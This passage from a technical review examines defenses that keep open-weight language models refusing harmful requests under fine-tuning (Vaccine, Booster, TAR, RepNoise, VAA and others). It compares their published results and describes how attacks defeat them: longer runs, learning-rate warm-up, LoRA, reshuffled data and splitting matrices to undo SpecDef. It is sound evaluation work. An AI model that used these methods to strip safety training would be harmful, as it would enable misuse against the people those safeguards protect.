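In Liu and colleagues' test, a one-step defense did better than TAR. But they trained with LoRA on a single 48 GB graphics card, far less hardware than TAR's developers used, so they probably tested a reduced version of TAR. Their result still shows that a defender with little computing power may do better with a well-chosen single step than with a reduced simulation of many steps.

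Targeted Vaccine also had a clear lead on GSM8K, scoring 18.0% compared with 34.3% for Vaccine and 69.7% for plain safety training. Its advantage depended heavily on the model. It lowered the score from 68.3% to 25.6% on Gemma-2-2B, but plain safety training already scored 2.6% on Qwen2-7B, leaving almost no room for improvement.

That 2.6% is hard to reconcile with the Booster test, in which Huang and colleagues attacked the same model with the same task, harmful share, number of steps and learning rate, and plain safety training scored 25.5%. On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues' test gave the higher score, 69.7% for Llama2-7B against 23.2% in the Booster test. The two groups used different LoRA ranks and different amounts of safety training, which is apparently enough to change the scores severalfold. Scores from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared, even when the attacks look identical.

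### Unlearned models under relearning

Fan and colleagues tested SAM-based unlearning against relearning on WMDP, a benchmark about hazardous knowledge, and MUSE, a benchmark about removing texts such as news articles and books. SAM consistently made the unlearned models harder to retrain.

Other methods of smoothing the loss also helped, which suggests that the benefit came from a flatter loss and that SAM's single worst-case step is only one way to get it. The result is weaker evidence about refusals than about deleted knowledge, because an attacker who wants to restore deleted knowledge has to teach the model something, while one who attacks refusals only has to get the model to use what it already knows.

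### A short attack with nothing but harmful data

The test of VaccineBooster in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* differs most from the others because its attack takes only about 125 steps and uses no harmless data.

Before the attack, all three defended models refused every request. Afterwards VaccineBooster refused 20%, Vaccine alone 30% and Booster alone 50%. These refusal rates may be too high, because the test counts any answer containing a word like "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal. VaccineBooster still had the lowest score from OpenAI's moderation service, at 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine.

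The ranking of the three means very little. There were ten test requests, so 20% is two refusals, and a second run of VaccineBooster with identical settings produced four. The difference between two and five refusals isn't statistically significant, according to the paper's calculation. The paper also doesn't compare the three with a model that had plain safety training.

The drop from ten refusals to between two and five is harder to dismiss. It fits the theoretical prediction that Booster should be weaker against purely harmful data. But without an undefended model for comparison, we cannot tell whether the defenses slowed the attack at all.

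### The attacks that defenders chose

In each of these tests of refusals, the researchers who proposed the defense also chose the attack. The table gives their default settings, using the SST2 test where there are several. It also lists the number of steps times the learning rate, a rough ceiling on how far Adam can move any one weight at a constant learning rate. The last column gives the same product for the earlier safety training.

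| Defense | LoRA rank | Learning rate | Steps | Harmful examples | Steps × learning rate: attack | Steps × learning rate: safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 8 | 0.00001 | 4,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.04 | 20 |
| Targeted Vaccine | 8 | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Booster | 32 | 0.00001 | 2,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.02 | 5 |
| VaccineBooster | 32 | 0.00002 | About 125 | 500 of 500 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

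None of these attacks trains all the weights, and none uses a learning rate above 0.00002. For the first three defenses, the safety training could move each weight 200 to 500 times as far as the attack could. The tests are less demanding than their thousands of steps suggest, because each step is very small and nine out of ten examples are harmless.

In all four papers, the attacker's harmful examples also come from the same source as the defender's data, either BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers, or a dataset derived from it. The first three papers take their test requests from BeaverTails as well. This matters most for Booster, which learns from harmful answers. Fifty of them were enough to lower its harmful score to 5.1%, but with 20 or fewer, the score was between 54% and 66%, well above the 33.7% for plain safety training. A simulated step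 that represents the attack poorly can therefore be worse than none, and the default test gives little idea of how well Booster's step represents an attack with other kinds of harmful data.

Huang and colleagues don't seem to have tuned Booster for the best possible result. They used the same settings for all four customer tasks, and some other settings they tested scored lower than the default. They also admit that the best settings vary by task, which is a problem for a provider who has to choose them before knowing the task.

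### Whether a fine-tuning service justifies the weak attack

One could reply that these defenses were designed for a fine-tuning service. If the provider uses LoRA with a learning rate of 0.00001, any attack will use those settings, and testing against a stronger one would be irrelevant. Huang and colleagues say in *Vaccine* that the provider should have full control over fine-tuning.

This reply works well for the learning rate and the trained weights, but less well for the length of training. Booster's test assumes that the provider fixes the number of epochs, but the customer chooses how many examples to upload, which determines the number of steps. Customers have honest reasons to upload more. On GSM8K, going from 500 to 2,000 examples raised the Booster model's accuracy from 13.7% to 21.3%, but it also raised the harmful score from 3.6% to 38.5%. To stay in the range where Booster works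 well, the provider would have to limit the number of examples and leave customers with a less accurate model.

A provider with that much control also has better options than an alignment-stage defense alone. Huang and colleagues compared Booster with Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on refusals during fine-tuning and discourages large changes to the weights. On GSM8K, Lisa's harmful score after 4,000 steps was 9.8%, about a quarter of Booster's. Combining the two reduced it to 2.0%, and the score stayed between 1.4% and 2.1% at every length from 1,000 to 4,000 steps. The combination also lowered accuracy on the longest run from 21.3% to 16.1% and used about 5 GB of extra memory per job.

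Booster is most useful as one part of a defense that continues during fine-tuning, which is possible only when a provider runs the training.

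## Tests that let the attack run longer

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can keep training. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* states that the 2024 experiments it describes were too short to demonstrate even weak resistance, and recommends much longer attacks to find the step at which a defense breaks. Zloczower and colleagues ran longer attacks against six defenses, five of which use a one-step perturbation.

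### Four ways to represent an attacker

Zloczower and colleagues chose the six from fifteen defenses they surveyed and classified by aim and by training objective. Twelve are anchoring defenses, which try to stop a model from learning harmful behavior. The other three (CTRAP, SEAM and SDD) are self-destruction defenses, which let the harmful training proceed but try to make it ruin the model.

The objectives follow four templates:

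- Six defenses aim to keep the model refusing after a bounded change to its weights or activations. Vaccine, Targeted Vaccine, SAM-based unlearning and VAA train against worst-case changes. AntiDote trains against LoRA matrices that a second network generates. LoX involves no further training and amplifies the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced.
- RepNoise tries to remove harmful information by pushing the model's activations on harmful answers toward random noise.
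- Five defenses simulate an attack. Booster, Antibody and CTRAP simulate one step, and MLAC and TAR simulate several.
- SEAM and SDD tie harmful ability to general ability. SEAM trains the gradients on harmful and ordinary data to point in opposite directions. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that undoing this is supposed to damage its ability to follow instructions.

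The fifteenth defense, KT-IPA, combines changes to the activations with simulated attacks.

Because every template covers only a limited attacker, Zloczower and colleagues predicted that a defense that resists an attack early on would resist it less as it continued.

### VAA

Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) performed unusually in the test. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) had noticed that fine-tuning makes a model forget some refusals much more easily than others, and that many of the same refusals fail whatever task the customer fine-tunes the model on.

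VAA first runs a real fine-tuning attack. The defender trains a safety-trained model on general instructions with 10% harmful data mixed in, and repeatedly checks which refusal examples the model now answers harmfully. Examples that fail at least once form a vulnerable group. The defender then carries out safety training with a sampler that learns to draw more often from the group on which the model is doing worse. If fᵢ is the alignment loss on group i, the training loss for that group is

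(1 − λ)fᵢ(w) + λfᵢ(w + α∇fᵢ(w)/‖∇fᵢ(w)‖)

The second term contains SAM's worst-case step, computed separately for each group. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to refuse under perturbation.

Chen and colleagues tested VAA with full-parameter fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. They measured Qwen2.5-7B's harmful score after each of five epochs, and the table shows three of the scores.

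| Steps | Plain safety training (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) | VAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| 375 | 31.1 | 28.9 | 25.1 | 20.1 |
| 625 | 33.1 | 29.5 | 30.3 | 22.1 |

Booster's lead over plain safety training shrank from 7 points to 3 in 500 steps, while VAA's grew from 9 to 11. The perturbation accounts for only part of VAA's lead, because VAA also groups the examples. In a similar test on a Llama model, the harmful score was 32.9% with plain safety training, 26.4% with VAA without the grouping, and 20.0% with the full method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VAA doesn't entirely prevent the loss of refusals.

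### An attack of 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues applied Vaccine, VAA, SAM-based unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD to four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They then attacked the defended models and an undefended copy of each original with LoRA for 3,375 steps, using only harmful examples. They ran each attack at three peak learning rates (0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001), which gave 72 defended and 12 undefended runs.

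Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints per run. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 new harmful requests, and a judge model graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the request. The harmfulness score is the average of these grades. The researchers also measured capability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests with 600 questions in total.

At the lowest learning rate, this attack differs from the defenders' own tests more in its data than in how far it can move the weights. The model trains on 27,000 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 2,000 in Booster's default test. The learning rate climbs to its peak over 337 steps and then declines to zero, so it averages half the peak. Multiplying that average by the number of steps gives 0.017, slightly less than the 0.02 for Booster's test. At the highest learning rate, the product is ten times larger.

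### Harmfulness rose in every run

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness increased by 0.372 on average, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520.

For example, the harmfulness score of Llama-2 protected by Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 after the attack at the highest learning rate. Its capability score also rose, from 0.451 to 0.537, so the attacker ended up with a model that was more harmful and better at ordinary questions.

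An increase of 0.022 and one of 0.520 count equally toward the 72 out of 72. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative, and the clearest case is Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so by that point having a defense made almost no difference, whichever defense it was.

VAA on Zephyr was the main exception. Its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. However, its capability before any attack was 0.425, about a third lower than the undefended Zephyr's 0.664, and it fell to 0.378 by the end of the strongest attack. The low harmfulness may partly reflect this lower capability, because the judge grades how useful an answer is, and a less capable model writes less useful answers.

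In some other runs, the attacker gained harmfulness but lost capability:

| Defended model (highest learning rate) | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Not given | 0.241 (peak 0.363) | 0.455 | 0.255 |

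With VAA, Qwen3 ended up no better than random guessing at the multiple-choice questions, which is a poor result for the attacker. CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only about an eighth of its capability while becoming very harmful.

Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly delay the return of harmful behavior. But they also report that in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model, so the delay in those runs can't have been long.

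Their curves don't measure short delays well. Fifteen of the 21 checkpoints fall within the first 337 steps, while the learning rate is still climbing. An attacker planning a 300-step attack would reach the full learning rate sooner and might do more damage by step 300 than the curves show.

### Is the single step to blame?

Zloczower and colleagues believe continued training moved the models out of the region each defense protects. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how far the weights moved. Harmfulness would also rise if the defenses had never produced a protected region.

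The results for SDD suggest that relying on a single step only partly explains the one-step defenses' poor results. SDD only changes the answers on which the model trains, without perturbing the model or simulating an attack. Yet on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, its score was within 0.012 of those of all five one-step defenses. Vaccine, which perturbs activations, did no better or worse there than the defenses that perturb weights. After 27,000 harmful examples, any model that can still learn harmful answers may end up about equally harmful.

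The study also didn't include TAR, MLAC or any other defense that simulates several steps, so it can't show whether simulating more steps would have made a defense hold out longer. Each run used a single random seed, which matters little for the overall pattern but makes small differences between defenses unreliable. Zloczower and colleagues chose settings by validation for four of the defenses, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the last checkpoint before early stopping ended training. Better versions of these two might have held out longer.

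Nguyen and colleagues did include TAR when they tested BECON, the defense they propose in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. BECON uses a version of Booster's one-step penalty and also tries to raise the condition number of the harmful loss, which is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. A high condition number can slow gradient descent because the learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the flat ones. They attacked Llama-2-7B with LoRA on purely harmful data for up to 100 epochs and measured the following harmful scores:

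| Epochs | TAR (%) | RepNoise (%) | BECON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 75 | 55.8 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

All three defenses ended with similar scores, although BECON simulates one step, TAR simulates many and RepNoise simulates none. Resistance can therefore wear off even when a defense doesn't use a one-step simulation. TAR failed first, but this doesn't show that simulating many steps is worse. As in the PATCHER comparison, TAR may have taught refusals poorly to begin with, and the table has no scores from before the attack to check this.

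The single step may still have limited how long BECON lasted. Nguyen and colleagues analyze plain gradient descent on a convex loss, and their guarantee that the attack progresses slowly is strongest when the harmful gradient stays small at every point along the attack. But BECON's penalty, like Booster's, acts only on the weights reached during safety training.

A cleaner test of a one-step perturbation compares the same defense with and without it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, made this comparison for unlearning. They counted how many fine-tuning steps Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct needed to reach 60% accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the results were:

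| Model | Steps to reach 60% |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 20 |
| Negative preference optimization | 40 |
| Negative preference optimization with SAM | 43 |
| TAR | 66 |

Adding SAM's perturbation delayed the attacker by three steps, less than the variation between repeated runs. TAR delayed the attack more but still failed after 66 steps, far sooner than in Tamirisa and colleagues' 1,000-step test. These results concern deleted knowledge, so they may not apply to refusals.

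### When refusals fail during an attack

Harmfulness doesn't have to rise steadily as an attack continues. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked three versions of Llama2-7B during fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. One had plain safety training, one had Vaccine and one had RepNoise. The harmful loss started at a different level in each model and fell in all three. The harmful score rose in all three, but more slowly with Vaccine and RepNoise than with plain safety training. This was an exploratory test with only two defenses, but it supports the claim that defenses delay harmfulness better than the longer study does, where the curves rose together.

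Wang and colleagues also report that, in the model with plain safety training, harmful loss fell early in the run but the harmful score barely changed at first. The score rose sharply in the last few hundred steps, when the harmful loss was leveling off. Their fine-tuning setup takes 2,000 steps, so someone who stopped the attack halfway could have concluded that even a model without a special defense was resistant.

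This timing is a problem for defenses that rely on the harmful loss. A defender who watched only that loss would see most of the change before the model started complying, and very little while its refusals were failing. The loss did move early here, unlike in the constructed example of a plateau, but its movement didn't show when the behavior would change.

The results led Wang and colleagues to move the defense to after fine-tuning. Their method, also called Panacea, uses SAM's perturbation on the harmful loss. It recomputes the perturbation throughout the customer's training and adds it to the fine-tuned weights at the end, which raises the harmful loss again. On math data with 10% harmful examples, it gave a harmful score of 20.1%, compared with 45.8% for plain safety training and 25.4% for Vaccine. The provider doesn't have to predict a later attack, because it adds the perturbation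 after the customer has finished training, but someone who downloads open weights can leave that step out.

### What a delay is worth

Whether a delay protects anyone depends on how long the extra steps take. Wang and colleagues measured an entire fine-tuning run at about ten minutes on one data-center graphics processor. Huang and colleagues' tests with sentiment data suggested that Booster roughly doubles the fine-tuning needed to do the same damage, which would take an attacker about ten more minutes at that speed. Booster also added 77 minutes to the defender's safety training.

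Each step takes more compute on a larger model. If compute grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same run would take about 17 processor-hours on a model 100 times larger, and doubling the length of the run would add another 17. That is still very little compared with the compute needed to train such a model. An attacker also has to succeed only once, because they can publish the resulting weights for others to use.

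Zloczower and colleagues cite a 2019 guideline by Carlini and colleagues for testing defenses against manipulated inputs. Carlini and colleagues observed that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 iterations but not 1,000, and recommended checking that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful. The defense Booster would fail this check in its own developers' tests, although the longer attacks in those tests also used more harmful examples.

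*TamperBench* (2026) cites an observation that developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defenses last only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

A defender might respond by trying to make the delay enormous, but there are theoretical reasons to doubt that this would stop a determined attacker. In the convex case that Nguyen and colleagues analyze, with a suitable learning rate, at most a fraction

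(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ

of the attacker's initial excess loss remains after t steps, where κ is the condition number and the superscript t is an exponent. With κ = 1,000, up to 37% can remain after 1,000 steps but less than 0.005% after 10,000. Raising κ allows for a longer delay, but as long as κ is finite, an attacker who keeps going gets as close to the minimum as they like. Real language models aren't convex, so this doesn't prove that every attack succeeds. It does mean that this theory supports a delay and not prevention.

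Rosati and colleagues show that an expert can also remove a very large delay without waiting for it to pass. Their defense, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs most) of selected weight matrices by a large number α. It then adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output, but the loss becomes so steeply curved that ordinary fine-tuning makes the model break down.

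The attacker can undo this by splitting an altered matrix into several layers that share the multiplication. If α is one million, for instance, adding two layers leaves a factor of only 100 in each of the three. In one test with these numbers, an attacker restored the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 60% in 100 steps, compared with 80 steps without SpecDef. When Rosati and colleagues altered every layer of a small model, the most demanding attack they report increased memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The defense completely blocked ordinary fine-tuning, but a knowledgeable attacker needed less than three times as much time per step as without it.

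They prove that this kind of attack works against a broad class of defenses that slow down training. They argue that flattening the loss, as Booster does, is no better, because a flatter loss lets the attacker use a higher learning rate.

A delay is more useful against people who aren't trying to remove the safety training. Rosati and colleagues distinguish these users, who damage a model's refusals by accident, from attackers. A customer who uploads a dataset with some harmful examples will normally stop when the model has learned the intended task. If the refusals last until then, the defense has worked, even if another 2,000 steps would have destroyed them. It has also worked if a provider caps the number of steps and the refusals last until the cap. For open weights, a delay of a few hundred or a few thousand steps may discourage someone with little skill or money, but it won't stop an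 attacker who can leave the training running overnight.

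## Tests that change the learning rate, the trained weights or the setup

An attacker can also train differently from the one the defender simulated, for instance by choosing another learning rate, training other weights or starting more gently. The most detailed tests of such changes involve TAR, which simulates 64 steps, and RepNoise, which simulates none. These tests are only indirect evidence about one-step perturbations. If 64 steps of real fine-tuning don't prepare a model for an attacker who trains differently, one step probably won't either. The benchmark *TamperBench* tests some one-step defenses directly.

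### TAR against 26 attackers

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks of 500 steps each on their biosecurity model. The attacks raised its accuracy to only 35.2% on average, half the undefended model's 70.5%. They varied in optimizer, learning rate, schedule, batch size, data and which weights were trained, but 20 of them used the same collection of biology texts that TAR had used in its simulated attacks.

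The six simulated attackers were even more alike. They all trained every weight with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004, and started at the full rate. TAR's protection was uneven when the real attacker used LoRA or a learning rate that TAR hadn't simulated. The tests included only one unsimulated rate, 0.000002, which is a tenth of the lowest simulated rate.

It is odd that a slower attack causes trouble for TAR. At that learning rate, 500 Adam steps can move each weight by at most about 0.001, while the fastest attacker TAR simulated could move it by 0.0026 in 64 steps. The slow attack stays well within that distance, so distance can't be the reason.

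The overall average barely reflects LoRA attacks, because only two of the 26 attackers used LoRA. If both had fully restored accuracy to 70.5%, the average would have risen by only about three points. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) object to the averaging for this reason in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, arguing that the worst case matters more for security.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that an early version of TAR failed against attackers who trained on hazardous biology for part of the run and on ordinary text for the rest. Accuracy after these attacks was 58.7%. They then added to its training a simulated 64-step attack that switches between the two kinds of text, and accuracy fell to 29.7%. The average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two switching attackers account for only about two points of this roughly ten-point drop, so the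 addition must have helped against other attacks.

This comparison keeps the simulated attacks at 64 steps and changes only the variety of attackers, which evidently matters by itself. A one-step simulation can draw its data from many sources, but it can't represent an attacker who changes data partway through.

### Repeating the attacks on RepNoise and TAR

RepNoise is a defense that turns a model's activations on harmful answers into noise. The RepNoise paper reports that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledges that high learning rates could break the defense.

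Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' attacks on the released RepNoise and TAR models with small changes. The percentages in the table are accuracies on the biosecurity questions, where random guessing gives 25%.

| Change | Defense | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data order, five runs | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | Worst run about as harmful as the undefended model at two of three learning rates |
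| Random data order, five runs | TAR | No recovery in two attacks, about 45% in a third | Over 60% in the best run of each attack |
| Widely used training software | RepNoise | Results varied between runs | As vulnerable as the undefended model |
| Longer warm-up, then a declining learning rate | TAR | Attack sometimes failed | Attack consistently restored most of the accuracy |
| LoRA instead of all weights | TAR | Partial recovery | Attack largely broke the defense |
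| Chat formatting, with answers read from the full text | TAR, first release | About 25% | Over 45%, without any attack |

The first and simplest change is to the order of the training data. RepNoise's developers had turned off shuffling, so their attack always presented the data in the same order and gave the same result. An attacker who fails once can try again with another order. For TAR, the attacks with other data orders took 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues later found that TAR consistently resisted attacks of 500 steps across data orders.

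The LoRA comparison best isolates a single change, because the data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps all stayed the same. Some of the other tests changed more than one thing at once. The two training programs also differed slightly in which parts of each example counted toward the loss. The new schedule changed both the warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its peak, and the learning rate afterwards.

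The last row of the table concerns measurement. The first TAR model had kept more hazardous knowledge than the usual test format revealed. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to biology texts accidentally included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The problem disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained.

But according to an earlier version of the study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the retrained model often answered basic biology questions with nonsense, and its accuracy on grade-school math was 4.8%, down from 74.4% without TAR. It also complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, compared with 4.3% for the original model, so training against biosecurity attackers had apparently weakened its ordinary refusals.

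Qi and colleagues looked into why TAR depended so much on the schedule. Under the developers' schedules, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the attacker's loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect the resulting oversized updates broke the model. With the longer warm-up, the first steps were much smaller, the spike mostly disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly to zero.

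TAR's simulated attacks never used learning-rate warmup. TAR may therefore have trained the model so that fine-tuning fails when it starts at the full learning rate, which does nothing against an attacker who starts with a low rate and raises it. This would also explain TAR's trouble with the low learning rate.

A flattening defense such as Booster shouldn't share this weakness, since small first steps fall within the distance it simulates. Larger steps are more likely to defeat it. In the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, training at the highest learning rate left defended Llama-3.1 models about as harmful as the undefended one.

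### Why a LoRA step doesn't stand for all weights

Let G be the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to one weight matrix W. A full-parameter gradient step moves W in the direction −G. LoRA instead adds sBA to the matrix and trains only A and B. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is sGAᵀ and the gradient for A is sBᵀG. A small gradient step of size ε therefore changes the whole matrix by approximately

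−εs²(GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

The first term keeps only the part of G that acts on the input directions A reads, and the second keeps only the part in the output directions B writes to. The rest of G has no effect on the step.

What drops out can be nearly everything. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 32, a small LoRA step can go in at most

32 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 32) = 261,120

independent directions, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million available to full-parameter fine-tuning. In a new adapter B is zero, so the second term vanishes. If A is random, the first term then captures on average 32/4,096 of G's squared length, which is about 9% of its length.

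A defender who measures the harmful gradient through LoRA can therefore get a tiny value even when the full gradient is large. This matters for Booster because Huang and colleagues used LoRA for both the safety training and the attack. The full gradient G is a sum, over the words in the training examples, of the error signal at the layer's output multiplied by the layer's input. Booster's penalty could shrink the LoRA gradient by shrinking the error signals, which would shrink all of G and protect every weight. But it could also do so just by making the terms of the sum cancel in the few input directions that A projects onto, and a full-parameter attacker could then use all the other directions.

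The same problem can arise between two LoRA runs. An attacker who attaches a new adapter starts with a new random A, and two random sets of 32 directions among 4,096 hardly overlap.

No experiment described so far separates these possibilities for Booster. In the PATCHER comparison, Booster did no better than plain safety training against the full-parameter attack, but that test also used a different model and different data. A clean test would compare a LoRA attack with a full-parameter attack on the same Booster model, matching everything else as closely as possible.

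### Why a full-parameter step doesn't stand for LoRA

At the released weights, protection does carry over from full fine-tuning to LoRA to some extent. A defender who flattens the harmful loss in all weights makes the gradient G small, which also makes the LoRA gradients sGAᵀ and sBᵀG small unless A or B is large.

A simulated step tests the loss only near the starting weights. A full-parameter step of fixed length spreads its movement over every weight matrix, while a LoRA attack moves mostly in a few directions and can follow them for hundreds of steps. The loss may drop steeply along one of those directions, farther out than the simulated step goes.

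TAR has a further weakness if its protection depends on large weight changes at the start of an attack, because LoRA's first changes are small. The LoRA attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues used rank 16 and s = 2. With the usual random starting values, the entries of A for a matrix with 4,096 inputs are around 0.009 in size. Adam's first step moves each entry of B by about the learning rate η. Each weight in the full matrix then changes by twice a sum of 16 products of size 0.009η with mixed signs, or about 0.07η. A full-parameter attack at the same learning rate would change each weight by about η, some 14 times as much.

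TAR did poorly against attacks that used LoRA, a low learning rate or a long warm-up, all of which begin with unusually small changes to the model. One guess is that these small early changes caused all three results, which fits the evidence better than explanations based on the length of the attack or how far the weights move.

### Whether these are corner cases

In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues call the failures of TAR and RepNoise "corner attack cases". They argue that research on alignment-stage defenses should continue, even though such defenses may face attacks that are hard to predict.

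The description doesn't fit most of the changes that broke the two defenses. Shuffling the data and warming up the learning rate are normal practice, and Huang and colleagues use LoRA themselves. In their own results, RepNoise also fails under an ordinary attack. Its harmful score in their default test was 32.1%, against 33.7% for plain safety training, and on Qwen2-7B it was worse, at 33.9% against 25.5%.

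Their case for continuing the research is stronger. Qi and colleagues agree that a defense can be useful without stopping every attacker, as long as its developers state which attackers it stops. They compare this to safe ratings, one of which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A fine-tuning provider could make a similarly limited claim, but it would have to test the defense with the exact software, schedule and trained weights its service uses, because an innocent change of schedule can matter as much as a hostile one.

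### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* addresses the problem of chosen settings by searching for the attack that works best against each model. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, five of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model. Four of these train on either harmful or harmless data, either with LoRA or by updating all weights. One trains on harmful data in French, and three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a prompt contains a particular kind of wording. The ninth attack alters the model's input representations and leaves the weights unchanged.

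For each pairing of a model and a fine-tuning attack, a search program ran 40 trials and used the early results to choose later settings. Learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001. The highest was 100 times the rate in Booster's default test. Attacks lasted from 16 to 1,024 steps, and the search also varied the schedule, the prompt format and, where it applied, the LoRA rank.

A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. *TamperBench* then kept the most harmful trial in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, had fallen by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search can pick a model that has lost much of its general ability, as in one case where Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

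At least one attack brought every model to a score above 0.74. Averaged over the models, harmful fine-tuning scored 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 when all weights were trained. Both attacks used the same data and number of trials, so the comparison isolates the choice of weights fairly well, although each attack could use its own learning rate and training length. LoRA's restriction to a few directions evidently weakens the attack very little. But most of these models have no special defense, so the result doesn't show that protection against one kind of attack carries over to the other.

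In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, letting the search choose optimizers other than AdamW, such as plain gradient descent, didn't produce stronger attacks. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 strengthened the attacks, raising the best score from about 0.63 to 0.7.

The released TAR model resisted attacks better than the other defended versions. Across the malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro before any attack was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model.

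### One-step defenses in TamperBench

*TamperBench* also reports its own runs of seven defenses, including Booster and Targeted Vaccine, on three models with eight billion weights each. Booster, with its published settings, had an average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Targeted Vaccine still scored at least 0.70 on the Llama models, and it reduced their accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 0.07 and 0.09, no better than guessing among the test's ten options. TAR lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

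Booster's result is probably not due to a faulty copy of the method. In a separate check on Llama-2-7B, the score after a LoRA attack was 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it. So the copy works against some attacks, but the search finds others that it doesn't stop.

Because several of these defenses target weaker attackers, *TamperBench* also includes a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. At a batch size of 16, the model sees only about 20 harmful examples. The researchers tuned Booster and a variant of TAR against the strongest version of this attack they could find, then searched again for attacks on the tuned models.

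The TAR variant simulates one step of plain gradient descent instead of 64 AdamW steps. It comes from the code released with Targeted Vaccine. Liu and colleagues reported that Targeted Vaccine beat TAR, but if they used the version in their own code, they compared two single-step defenses, and their result doesn't show how Targeted Vaccine compares with a defense that simulates many steps.

Tuning helped against the weakened attack, but by different amounts. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The one-step TAR variant's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both defenses scored at least 0.82 on all three models against the full-strength LoRA attack, with or without tuning.

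Booster stopped the weak attack on Qwen3-8B but not the strong one. Both attacks train LoRA matrices, so a mismatch between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning can't explain the difference. The strong attack can run 16 times as long and uses only harmful data, so the model may train on up to 800 times as many harmful examples, counting repeats. Because the attacks differ in both length and data, we can't determine from this comparison how much of the failure comes from simulating a single step.

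## When the fine-tuning data looks harmless

Booster simulates an attack by following the gradient of the loss on openly harmful answers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that training on ordinary datasets can weaken a model's refusals, even if the person doing the training means no harm. An attacker can use the same effect to get past a filter for harmful data. In both cases the weights may move in directions that the simulated attack doesn't cover.

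### Refusals can fail after 100 ordinary examples

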